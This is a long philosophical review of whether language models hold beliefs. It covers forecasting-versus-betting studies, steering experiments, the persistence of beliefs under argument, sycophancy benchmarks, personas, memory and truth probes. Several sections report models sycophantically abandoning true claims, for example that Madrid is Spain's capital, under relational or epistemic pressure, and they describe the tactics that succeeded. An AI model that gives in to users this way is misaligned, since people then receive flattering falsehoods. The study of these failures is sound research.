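*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) looked for this mismatch in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers first asked each model how likely future events were, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Then they showed it the market's odds and asked it to bet in line with its own beliefs.

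If you think an event is 70% likely and the market's odds imply 50%, you should bet on it. The models often bet against their own estimates. Even with the best combination of model and method, bets matched estimates only 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet the wrong way in a majority of cases. Nearly all the models had chosen the right side in a practice round with a fair coin, so they could do the task when someone supplied the probability. The market's odds are also evidence, and a sensible forecaster might move some way towards them. That could justify a smaller bet, but not a bet on the opposite side, unless the forecaster's estimate moved past the market's.

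In another experiment, Pal and colleagues asked models trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII approved in 1592, and told them to use a reliable search tool if they weren't sure. Most models searched more often when they were less confident, but the relationship was only moderate, and for some models there was almost none. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models tended to give up less confident answers more readily, but this tendency was also only moderate.

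*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap. The models' stated confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right, but they mostly failed to use it when deciding whether to answer. They kept answering even when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty, and did much worse than if they had declined to answer whenever their stated confidence was low.

Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both are probably partly right. The methods for measuring confidence may miss the belief that the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence for its actions to follow. If the first explanation is right, a better measurement would close the gap between measured confidence and action. Smolin and Wilder's results support this to some extent, since Smolin and Wilder don't treat any single answer as the belief. They found that weak models' stated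 probabilities poorly summarized what the models went on to do, and that the gap was much smaller for the strongest models.

One detail in Pal and colleagues' results fits neither explanation neatly. When they changed what the model was supposed to maximise, the direction of its bets hardly changed, with a correlation of around 90%. So the bets followed a consistent pattern, but a different one from the model's forecasts. An interpreter could infer one belief that predicts the bets well and another that predicts the forecasts well, which shouldn't happen if a single belief is behind both.

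Smolin and Wilder reply to this evidence that people show the same failures. We turn vague beliefs into numbers and choices imperfectly, our answers depend on how a question is worded, and our judgements don't obey the axioms of probability. Since people have beliefs anyway, this kind of incoherence can't rule belief out. That seems right, though sharing our mistakes doesn't give a model beliefs. This reply also doesn't account for every failure. When Smolin and Wilder's method finds that one number predicts a system's answers badly, as it did for some weak models, comparing the system with people doesn't improve the prediction.

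### Changing what a model takes to be true

None of these experiments changes a model's belief to see whether its behaviour changes too. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, came a little closer by changing the instructions models receive at the start of a conversation. They then gave the models questionnaires on matters such as whether the world is safe and whether human nature is good, and sent them dangerous requests to see how often the models responded safely. They use "belief" in the thin sense.

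A short text about mindfulness and compassion shifted more than half of the positions on one questionnaire. It also made responses to dangerous requests safer, and hardly increased refusals of harmless ones. Telling a model that it was an accountant who helps clients evade taxes also increased safe responses, but largely because the model refused more requests of all kinds. Across the instructions, models whose answers moved towards moral relativism also tended to become safer (correlation 0.66). But the same text could have changed the answers and the behaviour separately. On one model, even a preceding dialogue about arithmetic improved safety, which is hard to explain by a change in worldview. Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge that the link is only a correlation.

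A more direct intervention requires changing something inside the model. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They count as a belief any representation of a concept that forms in the model's activations in response to a prompt. For example, if a prompt says that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital, representations of Paris and New York compete while the model reasons.

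To measure the competition, they copied activations from the reasoning into the middle of a neutral sentence in a second run of the same model, and let the model continue the text. If it started writing about Paris, they counted Paris as present in the copied activations. A belief's dominance is the share of places in the reasoning where this test finds it. They then subtracted the false answer's dominance from the true answer's, so a positive score means the true answer is more dominant.

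Gemma's median score was 0.45 when the prompt made no false claim and −0.35 when it asserted the false answer. Llama's fell from 0.61 to 0.21, so the true answer stayed ahead. Mentioning the false answer in passing, as in "Ankara is a city" before a question about the capital of Afghanistan, had a much smaller effect. A false claim lowered the scores more when the prompt attributed it to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* than when it attributed it to an anonymous Reddit post, which is roughly how evidence should affect a belief. The models also tended to give the answer that was ahead during their reasoning.

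Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then tried to push the model towards the answer it hadn't chosen. They took an activation in which they could find only that answer, and added it at intervals to the rest of the reasoning, stopping just before the final answer. The model's preference between the two answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the direction of the push, against the 50% they would expect by chance. A push counted as a success even if the model would still have given its original answer, for example if it had strongly favoured Paris and now favoured it slightly less.

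The experiment gives evidence that these representations influence the model's choices, which Smolin and Wilder's method can't provide. It is less clear that the representations are beliefs in the sense of taking a proposition to be true. A model can represent New York without believing that New York is the capital of France. Adding the representation may make the model more likely to say "New York" just as hearing a word makes it easier for a person to say it. Mentioning a city in passing has a much weaker effect, which suggests that the dominance score reflects more than this kind of priming, but Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used that control only on the prompts, not on the activations they added.

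They also tested whether the models could report their own dominance scores. They sorted the scores into three levels, showed the model thirty labelled examples without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new ones. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Gemma was right in 39% to 48% of cases, while Llama reached 54% on questions of fact but did little better than chance on sentences with ambiguous pronouns. On questions of fact, adding a representation of the false answer raised the share of cases in which Gemma rated that answer's dominance as high from 17% to 47%, though the text of the question stayed the same. So a model's reports can depend on the state that the researchers changed, but they are too inaccurate to be a good way of finding out what that state is.

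## Whether a model's stated beliefs persist under pressure

Smolin and Wilder could predict a strong model's bets from its stated probabilities, but nobody in their experiment argued with the model, and a user who does may get different answers. We expect a belief to persist when circumstances change. Ana, the travel agent, still believes Madrid is the capital of Spain after she changes the subject to hotels, when her client comes from Seville, and when she is in a bad mood. If her answer depended on who was asking, we would say that she tells people what they want to hear, or that she has no opinion.

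Persistence alone isn't enough to show belief, though. A pocket calculator displays 4 for 2 + 2 regardless of any argument against it, but nobody takes this as a sign of belief, because a believer would change its mind if given good reasons.

### Certain beliefs and central ones

Some beliefs should be much harder to change than others. Ana would readily believe a colleague who told her that a friend had moved away from Germany, but if he told her that 2 + 2 = 5, she would question his judgment instead of changing her mind.

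The American philosopher W. V. Quine compared a person's beliefs to a web. A belief about where a friend lives is near the edge, so a person can revise it and leave nearly everything else alone. Arithmetic is near the centre and is hard to revise, because giving it up would force changes almost everywhere. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that some convictions, such as "I have hands", don't rest on evidence. He compared them to the hinges that must stay in place for a door to turn, because we can investigate one thing only if we leave others unquestioned. Someone who seriously doubted that she had hands couldn't settle the matter by looking, because she would have no better reason to trust her eyes.

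Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, distinguish a belief's certainty from its centrality. Certainty is how strongly someone holds the belief. Centrality is how many other beliefs, inferences and trusted sources she would have to revise if it were false. Someone may be completely certain that she had toast for breakfast, though almost none of her other beliefs depend on it. A scientist may build years of work on a theory that she considers only probable. The paper uses "core belief" broadly enough to cover both certain beliefs and central ones.

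People tend to protect their core beliefs even when they lose the argument. Zeno argued that a runner can never finish a race, because he must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. Someone who can't say what is wrong with this argument still concludes that something is, because she is sure that people finish races. Sokol and colleagues treat this kind of protection as a sign of a core belief, and they looked for it in language models.

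### Twenty turns of argument

The researchers chose five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that 2 + 2 = 5, and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. They consider the last the least central, but included it because a model should be very confident that the capital is Madrid. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In February 2026 they tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each dialogue began with a falsehood, which the model rejected, and could run for up to 20 turns, with a different persuasive move in each turn. They ran every dialogue five times, each time in a new conversation.

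The moves were of four types:

- Relational pressure appeals to friendship or trust, and treats disagreement as a betrayal of it.
- Epistemic pressure attacks the model's claim to know anything, since it learned everything from data that it can't check.
- Concession exploitation takes small admissions that the model has already made and demands larger ones.
- Meta-argumentative pressure leaves the topic aside and criticises how the model argues.

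None of this is evidence about the claim itself. Nobody showed a model an official notice that the Spanish government had moved to Barcelona.

The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement about the truth. They did not count a model that treated the falsehood as a hypothesis, or that admitted to being less than certain while still affirming the truth.

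All eight models from October 2025 gave up stated beliefs under pressure, typically within three to eight turns, and relational pressure was enough for each. Some, including DeepSeek Reasoner, accepted the claim that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after agreeing that they and the user were friends and that friends trust each other.

The newer models resisted relational pressure much better. Some explained which contradiction the user was trying to create and rejected the premise behind it, and some let the conversation break down rather than agree. They yielded to philosophical arguments instead. They first conceded an abstract point about knowledge, such as that their confidence merely reflects patterns in their training data, then accepted that it applied to the claim under discussion, and finally gave up the claim. The most resistant models gave way only when the researchers began describing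 the models' habits of argument to them. Sokol and colleagues eventually found an approach that worked for each of the sixteen models, though not necessarily the same one.

In their summary, models kept a claim as long as they had a rebuttal and withdrew it when they ran out. This failing differs from that of the older models, which gave in because they were eager to please. A system that gives up 2 + 2 = 4 because it can't refute a sceptic is responding to reasons, but giving them far too much weight.

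### What a lapse shows about core beliefs

Sokol and colleagues formally conclude only that they found evidence that these five beliefs are not core beliefs under the conditions they tested. Elsewhere they write that current language models have no bedrock, only argument "all the way down". Their experiment supports the narrower claim much better.

One problem is how they count. They mark a model as giving way if it did so in at least one of five runs. If a model gives way in a fraction $p$ of conversations, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one lapse is

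$$1 - (1-p)^5$$

A model that gives way in one conversation out of ten therefore has a 41% chance of getting the mark, and a model that gives way in half of them has a 97% chance, so the mark doesn't distinguish occasional from frequent failure. These figures assume that the runs were independent, which they may not have been. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero, so repeated runs should give similar results. A model that gave way once may have done so nearly every time. The paper doesn't report how often each outcome occurred, so a reader can't tell whether a marked model gave way occasionally or in nearly every run.

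The paper also describes the procedure in two ways. According to its methods section, the researchers stopped a dialogue as soon as the model gave way, but its chart of results covers all 20 turns and includes cases where a model went back to its original answer. Such returns matter for judging whether the model's belief changed. If Ana agreed with a difficult client but told him five minutes later that the capital was Madrid after all, we would doubt that she had ever changed her mind.

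Counting endorsement and suspension of judgement together hides another difference. Suppose a sceptic persuades a model that it can't know anything it learned from data. The model then has a reason to suspend judgement about whether Spain's capital is Madrid, and the same reason to suspend judgement about whether it is Barcelona. If it does so, it has followed the argument to its conclusion, as Descartes did in his first Meditation, but if it now says that the capital is Barcelona, it has abandoned the argument as well as its earlier belief. GPT-4o's response about the Moon landing is hard to place in either group, since it called accepting the user's claim "reasonable" without asserting the claim itself.

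The experiment also did not include peripheral beliefs for comparison. Calling a belief central means that it should get more protection than others, so we would want to know whether a model gives up 2 + 2 = 4 less readily than its belief about the population of a small town. An earlier study by Kim and Thorne came closer to this by testing whether models prefer explanations that preserve central facts. Sokol and colleagues describe its results as mixed, because the models sometimes protected such facts but often treated all claims as equally open to revision.

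Another way to test whether a belief is central is to change it and see what else changes. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) does something similar, drawing on Aaron Beck's theory in cognitive therapy that a person's core beliefs about herself and the world lie behind her immediate reactions to events. The researchers trained ten models from three families only on immediate reactions that stem from one core belief. The models' choices then shifted towards that belief at every other level of cognition the researchers measured, and for two of the three kinds of belief the change also predicted behaviour outside the questionnaire. Two elements of Beck's theory did not carry over to the models. The beliefs also concern attitudes rather than facts like the shape of the Earth, and the study doesn't show that they would survive an argument.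 But it suggests that models can have beliefs with the organising role that Quine describes, even if they defend them badly.

Sokol and colleagues tested no humans either, but they predict that people given the same script would more often keep the belief while admitting that they can't answer the argument. None of the models responded this way at the point where they gave in. The prediction seems likely to hold for 2 + 2 = 4, but people yield to pressure too. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged which of several lines matched another in length after everyone else in the room had given an obviously wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time. Many later said they had known the right answer all along.

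### Going along without changing one's mind

A model may also say "Barcelona" without having changed its view. A philosophy student may declare in a seminar that she can't know whether anything exists outside her mind, then look both ways before she crosses the road. Her behaviour on the road is better evidence of what she believes. In these dialogues the models could only talk, so there was no other behaviour to compare with what they said.

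Sokol and colleagues tried to exclude mere politeness by prompting for sincere agreement and not counting answers that a model presented as hypothetical. But a model can play along without saying so. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat, it described horizons as edges and the sun as a lamp circling overhead. Both a believer and a novelist would draw out such consequences.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, researchers can compare the two. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines reasoning models whose correct answers were challenged with generic social pressure, such as expressions of doubt and appeals to authority or majority opinion. It describes cases where the reasoning stays correct but the final answer yields to the pressure. A model that reasons its way to Madrid and then writes "Barcelona" looks more like Asch's subjects than like someone who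 has changed her mind. However, written reasoning doesn't always reveal what produced an answer, so this evidence is only suggestive.

A conversation can sometimes change a model's internal representations as well as its output. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examines directions in a model's activations that correlate with features such as whether a statement is factual. Over a conversation, a statement can move from the factual side to the non-factual side, or the other way. This mostly affects statements relevant to the conversation, while generic information generally stays where it was. So a long argument about Spain might change how the model represents a claim about Madrid but not one about the boiling point of water. A purely verbal concession wouldn't change these representations. But the direction might track what is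 true within the conversation, as a reader keeps track of what is true in a novel, rather than any belief the model has about the world.

### Yielding to evidence and yielding to insistence

The user in the Madrid case claims that the government moved the capital last year, which may have been after the model's training ended. Unlike 2 + 2 = 5, this could have happened, so the user's word is some evidence, and the question is how much it should count.

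Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 100,000 that Spain has moved its capital to Seville. Users joke and make mistakes, but let's say that a user is 20 times more likely to report the move if it really happened. After his first message, the odds should be 1 to 5,000. He then repeats himself four times, with growing irritation. Someone who has made the claim once will probably stick to it whether or not it is true, so the repetitions multiply the odds by about 1. Finally the model opens the Spanish government's website, which gives Seville as the capital. If that is 100,000 times more likely when the capital has moved, the odds become

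$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 20 \times 1 \times 100{,}000 = 20$$

or 20 to 1 in favour of Seville. The model should now change its answer. It would be wrong to do so after the fifth message, and equally wrong to go on saying "Madrid" after reading the website.

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Sharma and colleagues found it across models trained on human ratings, and thought the raters had probably preferred agreeable replies. *SPINE* (2026) measures sycophancy over long conversations. Some of these start from a false presupposition, as when someone asks why Spain moved its capital to Seville. If a model fails to correct the user in its first reply, *SPINE* counts this as ignorance. It counts a model as collapsing only if the model starts with the correct position and later abandons it. This distinction is useful because it separates models that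 give up a belief from those that never had it.

The researchers checked for collapse every five turns, and the collapse rate rose with the number of turns for every model. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest overall rates among the commercial models. The models that resisted best were also more likely to recover the correct position after a partial concession. This fits the idea that a strong model often keeps its view while softening what it says, though a model with no settled view could also leave a position and return to it. The rise with length is harder to reconcile with robust belief, because repetition gives a model no new reason to change its view.

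*SPINE* also found that models held out better when users pressed them to accept something unethical, such as a stereotype, than when users pressed them on a fact. It suggests that this is because training for harmlessness explicitly penalises a model for endorsing stereotypes, while no comparable training teaches it to stand by a correct fact against a persistent user. If so, how firmly a model holds to a claim depends on what its developers penalised, not on how much else in its picture of the world depends on that claim. Sokol and colleagues point out that a belief can still be real if it came from training. A

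student who was drilled in arithmetic still believes it. They think the important question is whether the resistance extends to arguments and claims that the training didn't cover.

A developer could get a perfect score on a pressure test by making the model stubborn. Belief-R, a 2024 test by Wilie and colleagues, gives models new information that should sometimes change a conclusion. Sokol and colleagues report that even large models performed near chance, sometimes changing their answers too readily and sometimes keeping answers they should have changed. Those models are now old, but a model that passes a pressure test and fails a test like Belief-R is more like the calculator than like Ana.

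### Whose belief gave way?

A user who argues a model into answering "Seville" gets "Madrid" when they ask again in a new conversation the next morning. Whether a belief failed to persist overnight depends on what we count as the believer.

If the believer is the trained model, it did not change at any point. Its weights already gave it a tendency to answer "Madrid" at first and "Seville" after enough insistence, just as a glass on a shelf is fragile before anyone drops it. The trained model also answers "Madrid" in new conversations after reading a genuine notice in an earlier one that the capital has moved. So it has nearly the opposite problem to the one pressure tests measure, because it keeps its beliefs until developers retrain it, whatever evidence its conversations contain.

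Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman instead assign beliefs to individual conversations. In a comment on the Substack blog pauldfr, Goldstein suggests that people talk about role-play because they look for one set of beliefs for the whole model, when each conversation is roughly its own agent. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman also don't want to divide the system more finely than good predictions require. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment gives some support for dividing it at least by conversation, since an instance's own estimates generally predicted its decisions better than another instance's did.

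On this view, the instance that argued about Seville did give up its belief for no good reason, if its concession was sincere. But the next morning's answer was not a relapse, because it came from a different believer. The view also changes how we should read the results of Sokol and colleagues, since their five runs become five believers. If one of five people stops believing in arithmetic after a long argument with a sceptic, we don't conclude that the other four never believed in it. Counting a single lapse makes sense if the trained model is the believer and the question is whether anything can shake its belief, but much less sense if each instance has its own beliefs.

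Chalmers identifies the believer, or at least the quasi-believer, with a thread, which is a series of instances that each receive the previous one's conversational history as context (quoted in Congdon, 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Whether we identify the believer with the thread or with the instance usually makes no difference to whether a belief counts as persisting. It does if the service switches models halfway through an argument. Suppose the first model defends the answer Madrid for ten turns and the second concedes at once. For Chalmers, one conversation partner has changed its mind. For someone who identifies the believer with the instance, the second model never held the belief in this conversation and only received a transcript in which another instance defended it.

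Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance to the thread because a new model can't use the old one's stored computations and has to build its own by reading the transcript from the beginning. In their example, Claude writes a rhyme for a line that ends in "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" becomes active before the model starts the second line, and it steers the words towards that ending. If the service switched models after the words "His hunger", the new model would receive those two words but not the plan, and it might end the line with "habit". A half-formed belief could disappear in the same way.

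Birch denies that anything lasts through a conversation, so on his view no believer exists long enough to keep or lose a belief about Madrid. Congdon partly agrees. He suggests that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens, each produced by the context and the weights used at that moment. On such a view, the pressure tests measure how the text of a conversation affects the next piece of text, rather than whether a belief persists.

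### Characters that come and go

Personas complicate the question of persistence, because an instance can change character mid-conversation. Users sometimes tell Chalmers that through long exchanges with a chatbot they have brought out a new entity, which he calls Aura and they often think is conscious. Beckmann and Butlin report that Lu and colleagues recreated such a conversation with the model Qwen 3 32B. They measured its activations along an "assistant axis", a direction that separates the default helpful assistant from characters such as ghosts and demons. The activations moved steadily away from the assistant end during the conversation. When the researchers pushed them back whenever they crossed a threshold, the Aura-like behaviour disappeared.

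On what Beckmann and Butlin call the instance-persona view, a conversation in which the model changes persona contains two minds, one after the other. A user who gets a model to say that Spain's capital is Barcelona may then have replaced an assistant who believes it is Madrid with a character who never believed that, without changing the assistant's belief. This seems more plausible when the user asks for trust and intimacy than when he argues about the foundations of knowledge. Sokol and colleagues didn't measure activations, so nobody knows whether it happened in their dialogues.

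If every change of mind counts as a change of believer, no believer ever changes its mind, and persistence becomes trivial. To avoid this, we need a way to tell personas apart that doesn't depend on what they say about Spain. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a model's possible characters fall into distinct regions, which the model tends to settle into and resists leaving. They have partial evidence for three such regions: the assistant, an "evil" character and Aura. If a model changed its answer while staying in the assistant's region throughout the argument, the assistant itself gave in.

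They also acknowledge a strong reason to regard a new persona as the same mind with a changed character. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod went through his brain, but people generally count him as the same man, partly because he kept his memories. A new persona likewise has access to everything that the instance computed earlier in the conversation, and it would be strange for a new mind to start with the old one's memories.

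Congdon thinks personas undermine talk of belief altogether. If you tell a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly", and he would rather call something so dependent on context a prediction than a psychological state. But an actor's lines also change with each new part, and we don't think his beliefs change too. Beckmann and Butlin draw a similar distinction between a persona and a more superficial role. An assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model in which researchers have induced the character more deeply does not. Congdon's objection is therefore strongest where a single instruction changes what the model does as well as how it talks.

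On Beckmann and Butlin's other proposal, the model-persona view, all of a persona's conversations belong to one mind. They compare it to a character in the television series *Pantheon*, whose captors run many copies of his uploaded mind at once, none of which knows about the others. The assistant would then be a single believer in thousands of conversations. It would keep its belief about Madrid in nearly all of them and abandon it in a few, so it would hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. Beckmann and Butlin aren't too troubled by this, because they think the branches of such a mind can differ after different experiences, as a person's beliefs differ from year to year. That is a good reply when two users have given two branches different news, but it is less convincing when one branch has given in to nagging, since the nagging gave it no reason to differ from the rest.

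### What a lasting memory would change

All of these verdicts assume that a conversation leaves no trace after it ends, but some systems already write notes that they can read in later conversations. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, and that keep a running record in plain sentences, called a memory stream. It proposes that if such an agent believes Madrid is the capital of Spain, the best candidate for that belief is a sentence in the memory stream that says so.

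Suppose the travel assistant gives in to the user and writes in its notes that the capital of Spain is Seville. The next morning it reads the notes and books the wrong train. Its stated belief now persists much better than before, but the user is worse off. If the assistant had instead recorded that the user insisted on Seville without offering any evidence, it could resist him sooner the next time. Memory helps a system resist pressure that comes without evidence only if the system is careful about what it writes down.

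Notes carried between conversations would also change who the believer is. If tomorrow's instance receives the whole of today's conversation, it is a successor by Chalmers's definition, and both instances belong to one thread. If it receives only a two-line summary, the connection is much weaker, and the definition leaves open how much of the history has to carry over. Notes would also somewhat weaken the objection to the model-persona view that separate instances share no memories, at least for a single user's conversations. If a user complained the next day that the assistant had sent him to the wrong city, the system would have a record of having done so, which would remove one obstacle to holding it to what it said.

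The notes can also conflict with the weights. An assistant might have "Seville" in its notes and still produce "Madrid" whenever a question doesn't prompt it to check them. If its belief is the sentence in its notes, it believes that the capital is Seville but sometimes fails to act on that belief. An interpretationist would look for a belief about the capital that predicts the assistant's bookings and its answers to questions about embassies and other things in Spain. If the notes guided only some of these, she might find no single belief that predicts them all.

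## Looking for beliefs inside the model

On some theories, whether a system has beliefs depends on what is inside it. According to representationalism, believing that Madrid is the capital of Spain means having an internal state that represents Madrid as the capital and has the right effects on reasoning and action. If Ana, the travel agent, believes this, then something in her brain has that content and is part of what causes her to book a train to Madrid. Her state is a belief, rather than a desire or a supposition with the same content, because her mind treats it as information about how things are.

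A system can have beliefs by the interpretationist's standard but not the representationalist's, or the reverse. Block's imaginary lookup table passes the interpretationist's test, but a representationalist can say that it believes nothing, because it has no single state that stands for Madrid and affects its answers about both trains and embassies. Conversely, a model whose answers change with every rewording of a question might still have a stable internal record of what is true. To find out, we have to look inside, which is easier with a language model than with a brain. Anyone who has the weights can read every number the model computes, change some of them, and run it again from the same starting point.

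Beliefs might be found in a model's weights or in its activations. Goldstein and Levinstein compare what the weights store to standing beliefs, which people keep while they sleep, and the activations to occurrent ones. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that you believe something only if you are able to give it up in response to strong evidence against it. By her standard, what the weights store may not count as belief, since nothing in a conversation changes it, but the activations do respond to new information. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that a model could have occurrent beliefs even if it has no standing ones.

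### What makes an internal state a representation

Philosophers disagree about what makes a state represent something. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the conditions set by each of the main theories. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The lists did not include the rules or a picture of the board, but the model learned to continue them with legal moves.

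Informational theories require a state to carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each of the board's 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the activations carried information about the board.

That isn't enough for a causal theory, because the activations might only record the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from them. The researchers edited the activations so that the probe read a square as the other colour. The model's next moves changed to suit the altered board, which suggests it was using this information to choose them.

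According to structural theories, the relations among the parts of a representation have to match the relations among the things it represents, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples that linked names of reddish colours to their numerical codes, and the model could then match names and codes for blues. It had apparently learned from text how colours relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to connect those relations to the codes. Gurnee and Tegmark found that a simple probe could recover the locations of places from the activations of Llama 2, another language model.

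According to teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its history. A toad has a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and the state represents them because responding to them helped the toad's ancestors catch flies. Training similarly keeps weights that reduce the model's errors. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is irrelevant that mutations are random while changes to the weights are not, since evolution and training both select states for what they do. Training a model to predict text could therefore select for states that track the world. But this doesn't show that those states have the job of being true, which was the subject of Hernandez Flowerman's argument.

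Fodor added that representations must interact roughly as thoughts do in ordinary reasoning. The evidence on whether models' representations do this is mixed. A model trained without any games that began with one of Othello's four possible opening moves played those games just as well. But other researchers found signs that Othello-GPT relies partly on thousands of separate rules of thumb. Vafa and colleagues found that models can do well on standard tests while their internal picture of a game or a city's streets is incoherent.

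A newer line of research looks for something like credences. Suppose a machine switches at random between hidden settings, and each setting prints letters with different frequencies. Someone who sees only the letters can calculate how likely each setting is. Statisticians call these probabilities a belief state. Shai and colleagues found belief states in the activations of networks they had trained on such data. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends this finding to ordinary language models that read the data as a prompt. For each of 40 such machines, the researchers trained a probe on 1,000 positions in the sequence and tested it on 4,000 others. The probes recovered the belief states better than would be possible if the model tracked only which letter was likely to come next. The results show that a model can form probabilities from evidence in its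 context, although the ones tested concern an artificial machine rather than a fact such as the capital of Spain.

Language models seem to have representations in most of these senses. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree, but argue that language models meet them to a much greater degree. However, a model continuing a novel, for example, can represent Seville as the capital of Spain without believing that it is.

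Goldstein and Levinstein are more tentative about belief itself, because nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act. Programs that use a language model to write software make plans, carry them out and revise them when a test fails, which looks like acting on beliefs and desires. However, the user sets their goals, and the several layers of training and instruction that shape their behaviour do not clearly give them a single set of aims. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem, since a small change in the prompt can produce very different behaviour. One possible reply is that the model's beliefs stay the same and it changes its answers only to placate users. If so, we need a way to find out what it believes without relying on what it says.

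### How researchers train a truth probe

A truth probe is supposed to provide this. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model with 32 layers, where each layer is one stage in the computation. The steps are typical:

1. Collect statements whose truth is not in dispute. One of their sets has 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false.
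2. Run the model on each statement and record its activations at one layer, at the last token. By then the model has had a chance to combine information from the whole statement. In this model the record is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Use 70% of the statements to find a weight for each of those numbers, so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. Test the probe on the remaining 30%, and then on different kinds of statement.

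If $h$ is the list of activations after subtracting the average over the training statements, and $w$ is the list of weights, the probe's probability that the statement is true is

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot h}}$$

Suppose there were only two activations instead of 4,096, with weights of 2 and −1, and a statement gave activations of 1.5 and 0.5. The weighted sum would be 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, which gives a probability of about 0.92. We can picture each statement as a point in a space with one dimension for each activation. The weights define a truth direction in this space, along which true and false statements separate.

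A simpler method, called a mass-mean probe, uses the difference between the model's average activations on true and false statements as the direction. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), it did worse than a fitted probe on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and about as well on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

Most recent studies score probes by AUROC, which is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A score near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but rates the false ones above the true ones.

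With so many numbers to choose from, a probe might find a pattern that isn't there. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked this by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones. Four types of probe trained on statements about animals then scored between 0.50 and 0.58, whereas all four scored 1.0 with the real weights. So the probes were picking up something the model had acquired in training, though it is harder to show that this was truth.

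### Two early methods

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used labelled examples to train a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. The network was usually right on their datasets.

Collin Burns and co-authors (2022) wanted a method that needs no labels, because people won't always know which statements are true. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. For each statement S, the probe gives one probability to S and another to not-S, and training adjusts the probe to reduce this loss:

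$$\big[p(S) - (1 - p(\text{not-}S))\big]^2 + \big[\min(p(S),\, p(\text{not-}S))\big]^2$$

The first part of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second part penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. Always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and 0.2 to "Madrid is not the capital of Spain". The loss is

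$$[0.9 - (1 - 0.2)]^2 + [\min(0.9,\, 0.2)]^2 = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$$

which is much better than 0.25. Probabilities of 1 and 0 would give a loss of zero.

But nothing in the formula refers to truth. A probe that gives 0 to every true statement and 1 to every false one also has a loss of zero. So does a probe that detects whether most people in Western countries believe a statement, provided that they believe exactly one of each pair. A probe for any property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair can have zero loss. The crudest such property is lacking the word "not". Burns and co-authors remove that signal by subtracting the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and doing the same for the statements without "not". This doesn't rule out probes for properties such as being widely believed.

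Language models keep track of what people believe, so a probe meant to find truth could instead find what some typical speaker would say. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) uses probes to look for the beliefs of different characters in the activations of a small model, Mistral 7B. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) give the example of telling a model that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what color the cup is.

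### Where the early probes failed

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They agreed that asking a model what it believes isn't enough. The model may give whatever answer suits its training, without using any internal record of what is true. They also thought that clever prompts can't solve this problem, because a model can base its answer on anything in the prompt, including the parts meant to draw out its beliefs.

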